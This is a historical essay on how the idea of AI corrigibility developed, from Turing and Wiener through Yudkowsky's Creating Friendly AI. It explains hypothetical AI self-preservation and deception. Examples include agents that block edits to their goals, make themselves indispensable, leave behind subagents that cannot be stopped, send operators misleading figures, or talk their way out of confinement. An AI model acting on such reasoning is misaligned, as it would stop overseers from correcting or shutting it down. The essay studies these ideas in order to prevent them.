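# The origins of corrigibility in AI safety writing before 2015

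## What corrigibility means and the ideas needed to follow its history

A corrigible AI system tolerates or assists outside correction, including being shut down or having its goals changed. AI safety researchers took the word from ordinary English. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that a corrigible person is one whom others can correct or reform. The technical use dates from 2014, but the ideas behind it are older, and several people worked them out separately, using other names or no name at all.

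Ordinary software is so easy to correct that the property hardly needs a name. If a payroll program pays somebody twice, the programmer stops it, changes a line and starts it again. The program has no representation of the programmer or the coming edit, so nothing it computes can affect whether the edit goes ahead. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper that set out the problem under its present name, described the AI systems of its day as correctable in the same way, since whoever found a bug could stop the system and modify it at will.

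Matters change once a program chooses its actions by forecasting their results. A reference article on LessWrong, a community website that comes up again below, uses the example of a machine that collects stamps. Suppose the machine predicts how many stamps each available action will lead to and takes the action with the highest count. Its operators now decide that it should collect bottle caps. If the machine can foresee this, the edit enters its forecast like any other event, and the futures in which the edit happens contain fewer stamps. If some available action also makes the edit less likely, that action comes out ahead, other things being equal, and the machine takes it. Nobody had to program in a dislike of editing or a fear of death. (Stephen Omohundro gave the general argument in 2008.)

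A machine that foresees the edit but can't interfere is as easy to edit as the payroll program, and so is one that could interfere but doesn't foresee the edit. Soares and colleagues therefore thought a working off switch was easy to program for a simple agent. They saw the difficulty in agents capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, persuading the programmers not to press it, or building new agents that have no button.

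### Utility, goals and subagents

Most of the writing on this subject uses a small vocabulary from decision theory. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. "Prefers" means no more than that: the function gives one outcome a bigger number than another, whether or not the machine has anything like feelings about it. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that picks the action whose probability-weighted average utility is highest. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

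EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* ; *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and p(*o* ; *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*.

Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets utility 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5. The agent would refuse a certain outcome worth 4 in place of the toss but accept one worth 6. The numbers are partly arbitrary. If they are all doubled and increased by 3, the toss is worth 13 and the certain outcome that was worth 4 is worth 11, and the agent chooses as before. But when a designer combines two utility functions into one, say one for normal work and another for shutting down, the scale of each is no longer arbitrary because it affects what the agent does.

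An agent has an incentive to cause an event if making the event more likely would raise the agent's expected utility, and an incentive to prevent it if making it less likely would. The incentive depends on how the agent scores its options, so it can exist for years without affecting what the agent does if no opportunity to act on it arises.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final one. The stamp collector has stamps as its final goal and pursues money and storage space as instrumental goals. Some instrumental goals are useful to agents with very different final goals, and in 2012 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom called these convergent. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, quotes Bostrom's definition that attaining a convergent instrumental value raises the chance of realizing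 the agent's goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations." Thorstad cautions about the singular "goal", because an agent may have several final goals, perhaps including respect for human preferences, and what serves one may obstruct another. Anyone who calls something instrumentally useful therefore has to say which final goals it is useful for and how much weight each of them carries.

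A subagent is a program or machine that an agent builds to act for it, including a successor to itself. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent running a construction project in which software it wrote controls all the heavy machinery. Whether the machinery stops safely when somebody presses the shutdown button depends on how the agent wrote that software. Switching off the agent's own computer might leave the machinery running.

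### Being able to stop a system, and what its incentives are

Writers before 2014 often switched between three claims without saying so: that operators can stop a system, that the system has no incentive to resist, and that it actively helps. A system can have any one of these properties and lack the others.

Whether operators can stop a system depends on its physical and legal surroundings as much as on its design, such as who can reach the plug, what copies exist, and which subagents are running. In *Human Control*, a mathematical treatment of shutdown, Carey and Everitt (2023) use the running example of a future chatbot trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. Their model has separate variables for the person's request, the chatbot's decision whether to obey, and whether shutdown actually happens. The last two can differ. A person who pulls the plug on a robot stops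 it whatever the robot had decided. An agent may also decide to obey after building subagents that take no orders. Carey and Everitt would not say that agent had shut down, because they count a system as off only when its subagents are off too.

An agent's incentives are separate from its operators' ability to stop it. Operators may be able to stop a machine that would prevent them if it could, but only while their restraints hold. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". The construction project is the reverse case, since the agent may not object to being switched off but may still have left behind machinery that nobody can halt.

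An agent can also resist being stopped without using force. The chatbot can keep a conversation going by ignoring a request to stop and opening a new chat window, or by steering the talk so that the person never makes the request. Carey and Everitt describe another way, in which the agent disobeys nobody. It makes itself indispensable, so that switching it off would do real damage and a careful overseer has good reason to leave it on.

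Not resisting shutdown is also different from seeking it. An agent that gained from having its shutdown button pressed would have a reason to get it pressed, if necessary by behaving badly enough to alarm its operators. The shutdown problem, the narrower question on which much of the technical work has come to focus, is therefore to design an agent that shuts down when a button is pressed and has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Thorstad's version drops the requirement that the agent have no incentive to cause the press, since he does not assume it is undesirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

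Active help is a stronger requirement than not resisting. If the shutdown button breaks, an agent with no incentive to resist shutdown may leave it broken, whereas a helpful one repairs it or at least tells somebody. Carey and Everitt make this point about utility indifference, a change to the utility function that makes the agent value two outcomes of an event equally, so that it has no reason to influence the event. They note that such an agent may have no reason to look after equipment that matters only during a shutdown.

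The sources differ on how much a corrigible system should help its programmers. Soares and colleagues say it must at least tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably assist them. The LessWrong article treats assistance as a stronger form of corrigibility and leaves it out of the main specification, because operators might prefer an AI to stay passive rather than help shut itself down. A copy of the article on Arbital, an online reference site, includes some requirements that are hard to classify as either passivity or help. One is that the agent should not obscure its thought processes from its operators. Another is that it should either keep its subagents corrigible or have no preference for building any.

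These properties can also be defined either by what a system does or by what it has reason to do. Carey and Everitt define obedience by what a system does. They call a system obedient if it would shut down with probability 1 were the person to request it. An outsider can test that without access to the system's internals and without assuming that it maximizes anything. The formal conditions in the 2015 paper concern incentives, which are harder to observe. If a machine has stopped on request a hundred times, we know that its operators could stop it on those occasions, but it may have had a reason not to stop and merely lacked the means.

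### Institutions and dates

Much of this history took place in two small organizations and on two internet forums, with a good deal of overlap in membership.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By MIRI's account, the original aim was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to think that making such a system share human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. The institute changed its name on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, and that the two organisations' names were easily confused.

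The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University began in 2005 under Bostrom, initially for three years. Sandberg (2024), in the insider's history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls an early focus on the ethics of human enhancement. AI was not yet the main subject. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. According to Sandberg, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

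SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was a mailing list on transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk. The volunteer-written *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first email to 6 February 2000, so LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* is too late in putting the list's creation around 2001. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" one, and warned that moderation might extend to its chat room. LessWrong began in February or March 2009, depending on the source, and some of its first users came from SL4. Yudkowsky started it with his posts from *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog begun in November 2006 that Sandberg counts among FHI's own outreach projects.

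In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power as a way to keep thinking machines in their place. Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 about machines that act too fast for people to interfere, and I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent" machine that would have to be docile. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which proposed a form of deference to programmers, reached version 1.0 on 15 June 2001. In 2008 Omohundro published "The Basic AI Drives", and the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* included a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI. Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Dewey wrote in 2011 about agents that learn what to value. Bostrom published the article "The Superintelligent Will" in 2012 and *Superintelligence* in 2014. On 18 October 2014 MIRI released "Corrigibility", by Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI and Armstrong of FHI, with a short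 notice, *New paper*, that called corrigibility a new problem area. The paper was presented at a workshop on AI and ethics at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas, whose workshops ran on 25 and 26 January 2015.

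## Turing, Wiener and Good on switching off or correcting machines, 1948–1965

Alan Turing wrote about correcting machines three years before he mentioned turning them off. His 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery" deals partly with machines that people routinely alter from outside. Turing called these alterations interference and distinguished two kinds. An engineer can change a machine's parts with a screwdriver, or can give it information that changes its behaviour, which Turing called paper interference. He thought of education as largely paper interference, according to the summary in KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, a chapter of an anonymous online course.

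In one of Turing's designs, a teacher corrects the machine with pleasure and pain signals. Two expressions, a "character" and a "situation", describe the machine's condition at any moment and, together with the incoming signals, determine its condition at the next. The character can also vary at random. Pleasure tends to fix the character, while pain tends to disrupt features that had become fixed or to make them vary again. If the machine keeps giving a wrong answer, the teacher applies pain until the habit behind it breaks up, waits while random variation produces other answers, and applies pleasure when the right one appears.

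Turing's machine cannot resist correction. "Pain" is only the name of a signal that loosens its settings, and the machine, like the payroll program, does not predict that it will be corrected. Turing treated correction as the ordinary way to make a machine intelligent, and the difficulty he saw was the labour it required of the teacher.

### Turing's two radio talks

The BBC broadcast Turing's *Can digital computers think?* on its Third Programme radio service on 15 May 1951, as one of five talks by British computer pioneers. The BBC's recordings are lost, but Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, reports that both the BBC's transcript and Turing's own script survive, so his wording isn't in much doubt.

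Turing asked where people would be if machines came to think more intelligently than they do. "Even if we could keep the machines in a subservient position", he said, for instance by turning off the power "at strategic moments", people would feel greatly humbled as a species (quoted in Gonçalves, 2023, *Irony with a Point*). He added that a pig or a rat might in theory overtake people too, but not for millions of years, whereas the machines, if they came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

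Turing supposes in this sentence that cutting the power works, and says that people would have cause for distress anyway. His words "even if we could" leave open whether it would work. He doesn't say that a machine would try to prevent it, or give any reason why one might. The phrase "strategic moments" implies that somebody has to choose when to cut the power, which Norbert Wiener later found hard, but Turing doesn't discuss that choice further.

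Turing's other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), comes closer to describing a loss of control. He gave it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC programme from Manchester. He assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible. Intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but this fear would probably be mistaken, since there would be plenty of work in trying to understand what the machines were trying to say. The machines wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. Turing thought they would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control in the way Samuel Butler had described in *Erewhon*. He doesn't discuss switching the machines off in this passage or, beyond the reference to Butler, explain how greater intelligence would lead to control.

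Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) is a satirical novel about an imaginary country. Its chapters called "The Book of the Machines" contain a treatise by a local scholar who applies the theory of evolution to machinery and fears that machines will come to rule people, though not through battle. He argues that people already depend on machines so heavily that humanity would die out within six weeks if all machinery vanished, along with the knowledge of how to make it. The treatise persuades his countrymen to destroy most of their machines. Butler's machines are hard to switch off because their owners depend on them. They resemble Carey and Everitt's agent that makes itself indispensable, except that no machine in Butler plans the dependence. In a newspaper letter of 1865, Butler had tried out the opposite view, describing machines as extensions of the human body.

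Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant all this. Gonçalves reads the radio talks as satire with a serious purpose, aimed above all at intellectuals who guarded their own power. On this reading, Turing believed the machines were possible but hoped that machines taught by individuals, as one teaches a child, would spread power more widely. That hope would have given him less reason to worry about keeping the machines subservient. He may then have talked of humiliation more to tease the proud than to warn the public, and it is risky to treat his remark about turning off the power as a considered view about safety.

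Another argument in the May talk matters more for what came next. Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who worked with Charles Babbage on his plans for a computer, had written that such a machine could do only what people know how to order it to do. Jones recounts that in the BBC series Douglas Hartree endorsed this remark and Max Newman had reservations about it. Turing rejected the usual interpretation. He agreed that a machine does only what we order unless it has broken down, but said that we may give the order without knowing its consequences.

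### Wiener on knowing when to stop a machine

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, with a 1948 book. On 6 May 1960, *Science* published a version of a lecture he had given in Chicago in December 1959, under the title *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He begins with a belief he attributes to the man in the street, that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He says people conclude from this that a machine made by humans must always remain open to human interference and to a change of policy, and that they had ridiculed Butler's predictions for the same reason. Wiener thought this whole attitude should be rejected.

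Wiener grants that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task, when criticism is useless. He compares this to a driver who may hit a wall before he can see the danger and react. The problem can arise with a machine that is faster than its operators, even if it is no more intelligent. Wiener therefore wants our understanding of machines to develop as quickly as their performance.

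Wiener's evidence that machines already surprised their makers came from checkers. A simple program scores each legal move by adding up weighted quantities, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also searches the record of past games for weights that would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones. It then plays with the new weights, so a trick that once beat it may no longer work. Wiener reported that such programs could outplay the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and he concluded that they escaped their makers' "completely effective control".

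In Wiener's checkers example, the programmer who loses to his machine can no longer predict and outplay it, but he can still stop the program in the middle of a game. The example shows only that a person can start a process without foreseeing its steps, as Turing had said. To show that this creates a problem for interference, Wiener needs cases in which somebody acts too late because he did not foresee the steps.

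Wiener gave nuclear war as an example. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so the programmers would have to use war games, and the machine would learn whatever the rules of the game rewarded. If the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win on points.

Wiener then turns to slavery, which he calls self-contradictory as well as cruel. The owner wants his slave to be both intelligent, so that he is useful, and subservient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", Wiener writes. He supposes that clever Greek philosophers enslaved to less intelligent Romans must often have dominated their masters' actions instead of obeying their wishes. He thinks that as machines grow more capable, the domination that Butler foresaw comes nearer.

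The slave passage comes closer than anything else in the article to the later idea of corrigibility, but it omits the key step, which is how a machine would come to have wishes contrary to its owner's. A human slave already has wishes of his own, and his intelligence helps him act on them. Wiener does not explain where a machine would get such wishes. The philosopher might also dominate his master without any contrary wishes, because the master can't judge his advice and ends up following it. The passage would then be another case of a controller who knows too little.

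Wiener says that human action works by feedback, in which we act, observe the result and adjust. Being able to change the machine's course isn't enough to avert a disaster, because we may lack the information we need to know that we should. He illustrates this by contrasting two medical conditions. A paralysed patient cannot stand because he cannot move his muscles. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand either, because he doesn't receive signals about his body's position. Similarly, the operators of a machine that handles data faster than they can follow may not know when to turn it off until it is too late.

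The bottle factory is his everyday case. An owner programs the factory for maximum productivity, and it turns out bottles that nobody will buy. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsold stock may have bankrupted him. Wiener gives no figures, but the arithmetic is simple:

unsold bottles = (daily output − daily sales) × days until somebody stops the factory.

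If output exceeds sales by 100,000 bottles a day, a 180-day delay in stopping production leaves 18 million unsold bottles. If the factory ran fast enough to double the daily surplus, the same delay would leave 36 million. Earlier news of the sales figures would have saved the owner. A stronger off switch would not have helped, because the existing switch worked and nothing in the factory opposed its use.

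Wiener compares the factory to stories about magic that grants exactly what people ask for. The comparison leads to his best-known conclusion, that if we use a machine we can't effectively interfere with once it has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire. Care over the purpose has to make up for the inability to interfere in time. An operator who could watch and intervene might get by with a rougher statement of what he wanted.

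### Samuel's rebuttal and Wiener's later remarks

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program that learned, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, under nearly the same title, with "A Refutation" added. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that nobody put in. Any intentions it appears to have, he argued, are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones that it derives from the programmer's by rules the programmer has supplied. Samuel expected programs that would revise their own rules, and even machines that would design better machines, but only after people had told them how. He held that none of this could ever give a machine a will of its own.

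Samuel was right that playing winning checkers doesn't involve wanting anything, and Wiener had invited the objection by writing about the "tactical intentions" of a machine's operations. But Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner without having a will, so Samuel's rebuttal doesn't resolve the problem of information and delay. Samuel and Wiener also meant different things by what people "put in". A programmer puts in the rules, and in that sense all the program's moves come from him, but he may not know what they will be. Turing had already made this point in reply to Lovelace.

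The "subsidiary intentions" that Samuel described might include an intention to avoid being switched off, a difficulty that neither man took up. A machine could form this intention in the same way that the stamp collector comes to resist editing, without the kind of will that Samuel ruled out.

In the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), Wiener added a chapter on learning machines. He had often heard that such machines posed no new danger because people could turn them off whenever they liked. He answered with his argument from 1960. To turn a machine off effectively, people need to know whether the danger point has arrived, and having built the machine doesn't guarantee that they will know this. The speed of digital machines also makes it harder to notice the signs of danger and think them through.

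Wiener tells a more modest version of the checkers story in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book with a preface dated August 1963. He admits that Samuel was no expert at the game and could beat his program after some more instruction and practice. He also concedes that, in one sense, the designer builds in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. But he still denies that the designer must have foreseen all its new habits, because a designer who had should have had no trouble winning.

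The same book also discusses what to do about delay. Wiener wrote that we usually get what we want by comparing our progress with what we expected along the way. The feedback "goes through us", so we can turn back before it is too late. We lose this protection if nobody can inspect a machine until it reaches its final goal. Wiener said that he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle with which he could take over if he found himself heading for a tree. The handle is an override, and the passenger can tell when to use it because he can see the tree.

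Wiener had less confidence in "failsafe" devices, which are designed to fail harmlessly. An engineer who knows how pumps fail, for example, can design one to empty itself rather than explode. Wiener considered the method of very little value against a danger that nobody has recognized, so it might be a necessary precaution but could not be a sufficient one. His objection applies to any automatic shutdown rule with a fixed list of triggers.

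Wiener instead recommended involving people early in the process. His main example is machine translation. An expert translator could teach the machine by correcting its exercises, as a schoolteacher does. The machine could also offer several versions of each sentence and let the expert choose, so that criticism starts long before the text is finished. He said the same of medical diagnosis, where a machine might pick out relevant facts but did not need to complete the diagnosis without the doctor. These arrangements shorten the loop, which took six months in the bottle factory. They also make the process slower. Speed is a large part of why people automate, and Wiener does not work out how much of it they should give up.

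In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published in U.S. News & World Report on 24 February 1964, weeks before his death, Wiener was asked whether it was too late to halt automation. He said the fact that computers are there to be used "cannot be turned off", and that the knowledge was irreversible, as it was for Adam and Eve. He did not mean that operators can't stop a running computer, though the phrase is easy to misread that way.

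Elsewhere in the interview, Wiener blames people for the danger. He calls robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people decide to leave everything to the machine, a temptation he attributes to laziness or cowardice. If people ended up less smart than their machines, he says, that would be suicide and not assassination. Machines could start a war only if people set things up to let them. He wants systems that would show what happens under many circumstances if somebody pushes the nuclear button, and above all when not to push it. In all these answers, Wiener assumes that people can keep control if they choose to and make the effort. That is hard to reconcile with his 1960 example of the Greek slave, whose intelligence was enough to undo his master's control.

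### Good's docile machine

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered machines far more capable than those in Wiener's examples. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

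Good's condition is unusual because it requires the machine to provide information. Wiener had worried that operators would not know when to intervene, and Good's machine would supply that knowledge. It would actively help people correct it, which fits the word "docile", from the Latin for "teachable".

But Good does not explain how to make a machine docile or how to tell whether it is. People who need the machine to tell them how to control it would struggle to check its instructions, and a machine that wasn't docile could give equally convincing ones. They would have to establish its docility some other way before they could rely on its advice. Good states the docility condition in a proviso at the end of a sentence, and most of his long article is about how to build the machine.

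### How much of corrigibility is already here

Turing, Wiener and Good between them mention the off switch, the subservient machine, the wrong purpose and the need for docility. But none of them describes a machine with a reason to avoid correction, which is central to the problem later writers called corrigibility. Turing considers whether people could stop the machines at all, and supposes that they could. Wiener asks whether people would know when to stop them. Wiener's subservient machine and Good's docile one raise the question of the machine's own disposition, but neither writer explains what would give it a bad one.

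The difference affects the remedy. Giving the owner of Wiener's bottle factory daily sales figures would largely solve the problem, since the factory does nothing to the figures. More reporting may not be enough if the factory's fixed program is replaced with one that forecasts the effects of its actions, including what the owner will do when he sees unsold stock. Sending him misleading figures is one of the actions that this program can evaluate, and it may keep production going. Wiener could treat information and the machine's purpose as separate matters, but in a machine of this second kind the purpose affects what information its operators receive.

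His problem remains in that case, though. An agent with no incentive to resist shutdown would still do harm for as long as its operators failed to notice that they should press the button. The formal conditions of 2015 concern how the agent treats the button and what it does once the button is pressed. They mostly take for granted that people will press it at the right time, a problem the early texts do address.

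Over the next 35 years, writers more readily suggested why a machine might resist human control than how to prevent it. In "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined such a motive with Wiener's point about the difference in speed between machines and people. He imagined being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than he did, and was fairly sure that he could eventually give them "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Vinge assumed that a confined machine would want to get out, as a human prisoner would.

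Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who built software agents at the University of Washington, took a more technical approach a year later in "The First Law of Robotics". The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human being. They let a user tell a planning program which conditions it must not disturb, and which it may disturb only if it restores them afterwards. A user could then keep an agent whose task is to free disk space from deleting files they care about. This limits the harm an agent does while pursuing its goal, but it does not address whether the agent would accept a new goal or an order to stop. In Asimov's scheme, that falls under the second law, which covers obedience.

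Later safety writers certainly knew some of these texts, but the evidence for influence is uneven. It is strongest for Good. Yudkowsky cited him on the intelligence explosion in 2008, and Bostrom quoted his sentence about docility in *Superintelligence*. The evidence for Wiener is weak. In 2013 a LessWrong post set passages from his 1960 article beside Yudkowsky's writing on badly phrased wishes and *Creating Friendly AI*, and its author was struck by how much they overlapped. That surprise suggests that Wiener was not standard reading there. Turing's remark resurfaced later, in 2017, when Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues quoted it at the start of *The Off-Switch Game* as an early statement of how hard it would be to control a machine more intelligent than people. Their paper presents a mathematical model of a robot that can disable its own off switch, whereas Turing's sentence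 had granted, at least for the sake of argument, that the switch would work.

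## Deference to programmers in Yudkowsky's early Friendly AI writing, 2001–2008

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the motive that Turing, Wiener and Good had left out and proposed a design to remove it. He defined Friendly AI as AI systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people without harming them. He had in mind systems that would rewrite their own code and might become far more intelligent than their makers. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI being limited or misinformed, and thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a system by force.

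His argument for resistance takes only a few lines. An AI has three supergoals, his word for final goals, and its programmers set out to delete the third. If the AI blocks the deletion, its future self will work towards all three. If it allows the deletion, its future self will work towards two. The AI compares these futures using the supergoals it has now, so blocking scores three out of three, allowing scores two, and the AI blocks the deletion. (Yudkowsky conceded in a footnote that an AI might rationally change its goals if somebody threatened to destroy it otherwise, though it would do better to cheat if it could get away with it.)

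The same AI has no reason to protect its subgoals like this. It pursues a subgoal because it predicts that doing so will serve a supergoal, and if new information undermines the prediction, the subgoal loses its value. The AI can even approve in advance a rule to drop the subgoal if such information arrives. Yudkowsky wanted supergoals to be open to revision in the same way, which requires that there be something a supergoal can be wrong about.

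### The goal as a guess

In the scheme Yudkowsky called external reference semantics, the goal written into the AI is a hypothesis about something outside the AI, namely what Friendliness really is, and the programmers' statements are evidence about the same thing.

Suppose the AI stores its goal under a label. If it aims to satisfy whatever the label contains, it can succeed by replacing the contents with something easy, a failure that AI researchers call wireheading. If it aims at the present contents, it won't replace them with something easy, but it will also resist improvements to them, as in the example of the three supergoals. If it aims at the external thing that the contents roughly describe, it gains nothing by substituting an easier goal and has a reason to accept a better description.

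Yudkowsky illustrated this with four versions of a conversation between a programmer and an AI. The programmer tells the AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should transform the universe into copies of the programmer. The first AI refuses to revise this goal because doing so would lead to fewer copies. The second decides that its real goal is the programmer's satisfaction with its goal system, and proposes to rewire the programmer's brain to maximize that satisfaction. The third accepts the correction but has already transformed the Midwest. Only the fourth, which has learned that it has been wrong about its goals before, asks before acting. It reasons that a ten-second delay does little harm if it is right, while acting without asking would obliterate the Midwest if it is wrong.

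How much a correction changes the AI's beliefs depends on how reliable it thinks the programmers are. In Yudkowsky's worked example, the AI begins 90% sure that some plan X is Friendly. It also believes that programmers usually object to unFriendly plans and almost never condemn a Friendly one by mistake. These beliefs divide 100,000 possible worlds as follows.

| | Programmer says X is Friendly | Programmer says X is unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
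|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly (90,000 worlds) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly (10,000 worlds) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

Now the programmer types that X is unFriendly. The AI rules out every world in which he typed something else or nothing. That leaves 9,009 worlds, and X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them, so the probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.90%. Programmers speak up more often about bad plans, so silence would also have been evidence, raising the AI's confidence that X is Friendly from 90% to about 95%.

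If the programmer objects to the AI's plan to make copies of the programmer, the AI drops the plan. The programmer then also edits the goal that led to it. Yudkowsky treated this edit as another statement by the programmer, because the AI can infer from a line of code that a programmer thinks it should have that line. He remarked that writing a craving for ice cream into the source code would work no better than typing the suggestion at the console. The AI evaluates the edit the same way it evaluated the objection. If it trusts the programmer, it concludes that the new goal describes Friendliness better than the old one did, and keeps the change.

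The AI also doesn't gain by cutting the programmers off. If it is 90% sure of its description of Friendliness, and an action has a 90% chance of fitting that description, the action has an 81% chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description usually doesn't affect the AI's choice, because it lowers every option's score equally. It matters when an option would stop further information from arriving. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that asks the programmers has a 90% chance of settling on the right version of Friendliness, and one that doesn't ask has a 50% chance. Disconnecting the keyboard would lose that advantage. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Creating Friendly AI*, an AI needs this structure by the time it can resist changes to its supergoals or form the idea that it should protect them.

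Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals doesn't achieve all this by itself. If certain signals raise or lower the probabilities, the AI may in effect be pursuing those signals, which would give it a fixed goal. An AI that gives three goals "probabilities" of 50%, 30% and 20% may also behave exactly like one that wants three things in those proportions.

### Tracing a goal to its causes

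An AI that learns about Friendliness from its programmers may eventually ask how they know. Shaper/anchor semantics is the part of the design that deals with this question. A shaper is anything that helps produce a moral judgment, such as a belief in equality, or the expectation that people should have a reason for treating somebody differently. An anchor marks a judgment whose causes the AI doesn't fully know, for instance when a programmer is sure that something is a bad idea but can't quite say why. The AI then looks for the causes by asking questions or reasoning about how people think.

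Yudkowsky's design allows the AI to correct the programmer. Suppose the programmer calls some policy moral, and the AI works out that he reached this view by combining a sound principle with a false factual belief. The AI keeps the principle, replaces the belief and reaches a different judgment. Yudkowsky also gives a much smaller example, in which an AI that directs traffic has been told, one vehicle at a time, that thousands of vehicles should each travel at 40 miles an hour. If a programmer then says with 0.001% confidence that the next one should travel at 39, the AI will still think 40 is more likely to be right. Yudkowsky called this a tiny amount of independence from the programmers and wanted the finished AI to have much more.

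Causal validity semantics applies the same treatment to the AI's whole design. Its central rule is that effects can't have greater validity than their causes. Yudkowsky imagines an AI typing the word "friendly" when a stray "q" turns it into "frqendly". Nothing suggests that the change is an improvement, so the AI corrects the spelling and carries on. He saw a programmer's mistake, a badly designed goal system and a bit flipped by radiation as the same kind of interruption between what the programmers intended and what the AI does. When the AI traces a goal to such an accident, it stops treating the goal as valid and restores what should have been there. The rule also applies to itself, so if the programmers came to regret causal validity semantics, the AI would ideally agree with them and remove it. In *Re: QUES: CFAI*, a contributor to the SL4 mailing list summarized the idea as "Be the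 AI that the best possible programmer would have built."

Such an AI accepts the edit in the example of the copies because the programmer's horror is good evidence that something went wrong. By the same reasoning, it could reject an edit that it traced to a typing error or a lie. This differs from corrigibility in its later sense. For Soares and colleagues, a correction was whatever the system's creators regarded as one, and the system didn't get to decide whether they were right.

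### Concealment, lies and shutdown

Because programmers can correct only what they know about, Yudkowsky proposed the rule "Never try to conceal your actions or cognitive state from your human programmers." It was his main example of an ethical injunction, a rule with no exceptions. Such a rule makes sense when the AI is more likely to break it by mistake than with good reason.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to understand the rule against concealing its thoughts from its programmers as well as follow it. In his account, programmers observe the AI, infer its idea of Friendliness, compare this with their own better idea, and make changes. Concealment would interrupt this process and leave the AI less Friendly than it could have been. If a young AI predicts that its programmers would panic and rewrite it if they knew what it was thinking, they would probably be right to panic. An AI that understood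 this reasoning could extend the rule by itself, for example by not tampering with the interface through which programmers make changes.

Yudkowsky admitted that concealment might occasionally be right, if the programmers were about to make a serious mistake. But he judged that case less likely and less disastrous than one in which the AI had gone wrong, and the AI's reasoning might look the same in both. A young AI should therefore want safeguards that its future self couldn't defeat, even if they would also block justified concealment. He suggested a subsystem that records the AI's thoughts in readable form where the AI can't tamper with them, so that an intention to hide something would be on record before the AI could act on it. More generally, he thought a young AI should follow human decisions even when they looked catastrophic, after complaining as much as possible. He didn't intend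 these constraints to be permanent, and could easily think of circumstances in which he would want an AI far more intelligent than people to conceal its actions from him.

Yudkowsky also argued that the programmers have to be honest. If they claim 99% confidence in each of 100 statements and five turn out to be false, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 95%. Honest mistakes do limited damage, but a deliberate lie about something basic, with more lies to support it, could discredit nearly everything the programmers had told the AI, including their assurance that programmers are reliable. That assurance is circular, but Yudkowsky argued that it may still be true. He accepted that it couldn't remove distrust the AI had arrived at independently.

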